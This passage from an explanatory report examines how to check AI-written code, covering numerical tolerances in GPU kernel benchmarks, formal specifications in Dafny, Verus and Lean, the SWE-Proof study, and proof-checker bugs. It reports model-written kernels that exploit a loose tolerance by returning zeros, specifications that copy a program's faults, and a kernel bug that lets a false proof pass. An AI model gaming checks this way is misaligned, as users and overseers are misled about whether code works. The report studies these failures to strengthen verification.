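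Here too, the model's final score should come from inputs not used during repair. Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, describe a translator that searches for inputs on which the C and Rust programs behave differently and gives them to the model to repair the code. They count a translation as successful if the search finds no difference within a time limit, but note that this does not prove equivalence. Of the 25 systems in Hassnain's survey that run the code on inputs during repair, only six have results reported on other inputs.

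Agreement among a model's own samples is a riskier reward. If most samples of `dedupe` sort their output, this reward would favour the sorted version every time. Training does not average out this kind of persistent false acceptance.

### Numerical code and tolerances

Programmers often want a faster version of code that already works, so a reference is available. AI models now write many GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of AI systems on graphics processors. The difficulty is that two correct kernels can give slightly different numbers, because computers round at each step. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A fast kernel usually adds numbers in a different order from the reference, so tests allow a tolerance. They accept an output o when

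|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol × |r|,

where r is the reference output, atol is a fixed allowance and rtol is an allowance in proportion to r.

KernelBench, a benchmark of model-written kernels, sets both allowances to 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) shows that a kernel that returns only zeros can pass one of the tasks. The task is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 numbers, so a typical fraction is about 0.0000025, far below the allowance. Two model-written kernels exploited this gap. If training rewarded speed as well as correctness, a kernel that skipped the work would have an advantage.

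A smaller tolerance can reject correct kernels. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) argues that KernelBench's limit of 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers is too strict for kernels that add in a different order, and recommends 0.001. But the same 0.0001 limit is too loose for softmax, because it is 40 times the typical softmax value and a kernel that returned zeros would pass.

The reference may also be less accurate than the code being tested. In one case from Shi's *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), the correct value was about 0.00146491. The kernel returned 0.00146484, but the reference, which used 16-bit arithmetic, returned 0.0018158. In the same study, the default tolerances of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, rejected 24% of correct runs of kernels from one library, often for this reason. A more precise reference helps. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) used 64-bit arithmetic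 and generated varied inputs, and its checks caught all nine faulty kernels in a small collection and accepted all 15 correct ones.

Some errors can be detected without setting a numerical tolerance. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) rejects a kernel that crashes, gives different answers on repeated runs, or returns an ordinary number where the reference reports an invalid result. A property test can also help, since checking that each softmax row sums to roughly 1 would catch the kernel that returns zeros.

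Shi's own method calculates a separate limit for each output number, using a reference program annotated with the places where the kernel rounds. On 13 kernels, it caught 116 of 124 planted bugs, while four fixed tolerances each caught between 59 and 83. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two types of GPU. Someone has to write the annotated reference, and the guarantee depends on assumptions about how the hardware rounds.

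## What a machine-checked proof adds

All the testing methods described so far run a program on chosen inputs. A proof can cover every permitted input, including lists of any length, without running the program. Tools called program verifiers check such proofs.

### Program, specification and proof

A verifier takes in three things, which *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of verified algorithms, lists as an implementation, a specification and a proof. The specification has two parts. The precondition P(x) describes the permitted inputs, and the postcondition Q(x, y) describes which outputs are acceptable for each input. If the verifier accepts a program p, then

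for every x such that P(x) holds, Q(x, p(x)) also holds.

This guarantee resembles the definition of correctness in the first section, but the precondition P and postcondition Q are formulas that someone wrote, and they may not match what the user wanted. Some verifiers require a proof that the program stops. Without one, acceptance shows only partial correctness, so a function that never returns can pass.

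Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, which verifies Rust programs, do much of the proving automatically. The programmer adds hints, such as a loop invariant, which is a condition that holds on every pass through a loop. The verifier turns the program, the specification and the hints into logical formulas and gives them to a solver. For a loop, the solver has to show that the invariant holds before the first pass, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition when the loop ends. These three steps cover any number of passes. In Lean, a person or a model usually writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step.

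A rejection means only that the verifier found no proof. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a correct C function that counts the cells in a diamond shape with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the specification. The verifier Frama-C proved it at once, but this showed little more than that the code computes its own formula. When the model was also given the problem statement, it defined the shape layer by layer, as the statement does. Frama-C could not prove that the formula gave the same count, even though this specification was closer to the requirement.

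### Leaving out a clause

In Dafny, the three `dedupe` properties from the section on property-based testing become three clauses of a specification:

```dafny
// the number of elements before the first v
function First(xs: seq<int>, v: int): int {
  if |xs| == 0 || xs[0] == v then 0 else 1 + First(xs[1..], v)
}

method Dedupe(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  // no duplicates
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] != ys[j]
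  // same elements
  ensures forall x :: x in ys <==> x in xs
  // order of first appearance
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==>
            First(xs, ys[i]) < First(xs, ys[j])
```

If the programmer forgot the last clause, the verifier would accept a Dafny version of the faulty candidate, `sorted(set(xs))`, even though it returns elements in the wrong order. The candidate satisfies the other two clauses on every list, so a valid proof exists.

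No sound proof can exist with the order clause in place. For the input `[2, 1, 2]`, the output puts 1 before 2, so the clause requires `First(xs, 1) < First(xs, 2)`. But in `xs`, 2 first appears at position 0 and 1 at position 1.

A precondition can hide the same error. If the programmer keeps all three clauses but also requires `xs` to be in ascending order already, the candidate is correct on every input the precondition allows, and the verifier can accept it. If no input satisfied the precondition, any program would pass verification, like the vacuous model-checker pass in the previous section.

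### SWE-Proof

Most research on verified code uses short, self-contained problems and supplies the specification. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) applied verification to all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, AI agents wrote a formal specification, a version of the reference fix in a language the verifier can read, and any proof the verifier needed. The agents did this separately for three verifiers: Nagini, which checks Python with added conditions; Velvet, which checks programs in a small language built inside Lean; and Lean itself.

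A fix usually calls other functions in the repository, and proving all of those correct would take far too much work. The agents instead summarised unchanged functions with axioms, which are statements that a proof assumes without proving them. In one Matplotlib issue, the axes cut off part of a histogram because the program had worked out its bounds from a simplified outline. The specification requires the smallest box that contains every point of the outline. The fix calls an existing function with simplification switched off, and an axiom states that this call returns every point in order. The Nagini versions use 264 axioms across 137 issues. The Lean versions use only 3, because Lean can often define the other function in full or prove the result whatever that function does.

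The researchers accepted a specification only after a series of checks. The verifier had to accept the reference fix and reject the original faulty code. It also had to reject at least 80% of the mutants of each fix, and across this set and a second one, only 211 of 25,457 mutants survived. Other models then tested the specification by writing wrong programs that might satisfy it and unusual but correct programs that might not. The researchers kept 16,118 of these programs for the 500 issues, and the verifier gives the expected verdict on all of them, partly because the researchers revised the specification after any failure. People inspected only some of the finished specifications by hand.

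#### Patches that passed the tests

Claude Opus 4.8, working from the issue alone, passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 issues. For each passing patch, a model then tried to write a test that the patch would fail and the reference patch would pass. This audit overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%, and lowered the score to 58.2%. Ma and colleagues say that it overturned 26.8% of the passing patches, but that figure is the drop in the score in percentage points.

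This number may be unreliable because, according to one appendix, the audit of these patches had not been run, although the results include it. The size of the effect is plausible, since a similar audit of another group of patches overturned 122 of 421 (29.0%). But the auditors used a specification based partly on the reference patch, which may settle questions that the issue leaves open. The audit by Yao and colleagues, which counted only behaviour that the task description requires, rejected 7.6% of a newer model's passing patches.

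#### Supplying a specification

The next table shows how the same model did with different kinds of help. The second set is the 242 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro for which the agents could build specifications for every verifier. Where the table gives a range, it spans the results from the three verifiers.

| What the model had besides the issue | SWE-bench Verified, passed tests | SWE-Bench Pro, passed tests |
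|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% | 61.2% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% | 49.2% to 50.8% |
| The functions and files to change | 88.2% | 61.2% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 94.0% to 96.2% | 55.8% to 59.9% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% | 73.1% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a correct formal specification raised the score from 85.0% to an average of 95.1%. About 3 of those 10 points could come from the specification showing where to make the change. Some of the rest may come from information missing from the issue. In one scikit-learn issue, the reporter suggested capping a list of thresholds at 1, but the developers' fix starts the list with infinity and their test checks for it, so any specification that matched the fix had to mention infinity. The researchers recorded unavoidable disclosures like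 this for 11 to 37 of the 500 issues, depending on the verifier.

Patches written from English specifications did even better on the tests, so a specification did not need to be formal to help a model pass them. The researchers argue that formality matters for the errors that tests miss. When they audited the patches written from English specifications, the score fell from 97.8% to 80.0%. When they required the formal group to verify its code, the average fell by only 0.9 points, to 94.2%. But the two groups faced different checks. The formal group had to prove a separate version of the fix correct, and three model judges decided whether that version matched the Python patch. The auditors searched for failing inputs in the English group's patches, but nobody did this for the formal group's. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from formality.

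The benefit of a formal specification also disappeared on SWE-Bench Pro. Its reference patches change about 146 lines on average, ten times as many as those in Verified, but its specifications describe no more functions than Verified's do. Ma and colleagues suggest that specifying the central behaviour drew the model's attention away from the rest of the change. For another 22 tasks, the agents could not build a specification for any of the verifiers, mostly because the change only renamed or moved code without affecting any computed value.

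#### When the model writes the specification

Asking the model to write and verify its own specification did not improve the score on Verified and lowered the score on Pro by about ten points. The model could usually complete the proof. In one Nagini run on Verified, 498 of 500 attempts produced a verified program, but 69 of those failed the hidden tests.

One of the 69 concerned a date form in Django that crashed with an overflow error if someone entered the year 1234567821345678. Django already caught one kind of error from impossible dates and returned substitute text, so the model made it catch the overflow error as well. The model's specification divided results into valid dates and substitutes but did not define the text of a substitute. Nagini accepted the proof on the first attempt. The developers' fix also satisfies this specification, but it returns "0-0-0", which the form then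 rejects as invalid, while the model's patch returns "1234567821345678-1-1".

The researchers also had the model write specifications without a patch, and three model auditors judged each one. On average, only 56% passed, with 46.0% for Nagini, 60.0% for Velvet and 61.4% for Lean. The main problem was faithfulness. The auditors found that 42.5% of specifications omitted behaviour the issue required, but only 3.9% let a wrong version of a function they described pass verification. A model can therefore describe one function precisely and leave out another that the fix needs.

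In the earlier experiment, where the model also wrote a patch, 92.3% of specifications failed the same audit when the patch failed the hidden tests, compared with 50.5% when the patch passed. The auditors did not see the patches or their results, so the gap is evidence that their judgements are informative.

### How often model-written specifications are faithful

Judging a specification usually requires an expert to write a correct one for comparison. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Verus-SpecGym* by turning specifications into programs they could run. Models wrote specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The researchers ran each specification on the site's official tests and on "hacks", inputs competitors designed to break one another's solutions. A specification counted as faithful only if it accepted every valid input and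 correct output, and rejected every invalid input and wrong output.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote faithful specifications for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%, and open models for 21.5% to 25.5%. Newer models may do better. These rates were measured with tests, and adding more tests steadily lowered them, so some of the specifications that passed may still be wrong. When a model judged the specifications instead, it missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

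The researchers illustrate an incomplete specification with a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. If the specification omits "leftmost", it accepts position 3 for the number 20 in `[10, 20, 20, 20, 30]`, although the right answer is 1. The missing order clause for `dedupe` is the same kind of omission.

A model that sees faulty code may also write the fault into the specification. In the study that included the diamond example, Wang and colleagues gave three models 903 incorrect C programs and the problem statements, without telling them that the programs were wrong. The models produced 1,730 syntactically valid specifications, and 185 of these let the incorrect program pass verification. The researchers used tests to classify the 185, and judged that 111 had followed the program's mistake and 74 were too weak to detect it. The other 1,545 did not lead to a proof,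 but that is weak evidence of a bug, because the same models' specifications led to a proof in only 277 of 1,500 attempts on correct programs.

These errors make verifier acceptance a poor reward for a model that writes its own specifications. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted with model-written specifications, and 23.6% failed at least one test of whether the specification was correct on a known case. When both models used the same method, Verus accepted DeepSeek-Reasoner's work on 24 percentage points more tasks than Llama 4 Maverick's. A reward for acceptance alone would therefore have favoured DeepSeek-Reasoner, even though the two models' specifications matched the reference about equally often.

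### What remains assumed

A proof cannot establish that a formal specification matches an intention expressed only in ordinary language, and there may be no single right specification. One Django issue in SWE-Proof asks the program to clear an object's identifier after deleting the object. The Nagini specification also requires the program to issue exactly one deletion command and leave the object unchanged if the database refuses. The Velvet specification requires the program only to clear the identifier and report the right count. Both specifications passed every check, but a program could satisfy one and not the other.

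The proofs also assume that the axioms correctly describe the surrounding code. If the Matplotlib function sometimes dropped a point, the proof about the box would remain valid, but the chart could still be cut off. The researchers tested axioms by calling the real functions. In 25.7 million observations across the two sets of tasks, they found no contradiction in any specification they accepted. This is good evidence, but like all testing, it covers only the cases that were tried.

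The program that the verifier checks is not the Python code that runs. The researchers compared their verified fixes with the real patched functions on 129.8 million inputs for SWE-bench Verified and found no disagreement. For Velvet and Lean, an agent first had to translate the verified version into Python, a step Ma and colleagues call the weakest link in the guarantee. When a verified program runs directly, its compiler can still introduce errors unless it has been verified too, as CompCert has. The software that a program relies on while it runs can also be faulty. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a verified version of zlib, a compression library, that exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime.

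The proof checker can also have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes one, fixed in July, that let a malicious program make Lean's kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. This matters if a model earns a reward whenever the kernel accepts its proof. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one that its developers have since fixed. The researcher who discovered the kernel bug showed that a single proof could exploit both. Using two checkers therefore reduces the risk of accepting a false proof but does not remove it.
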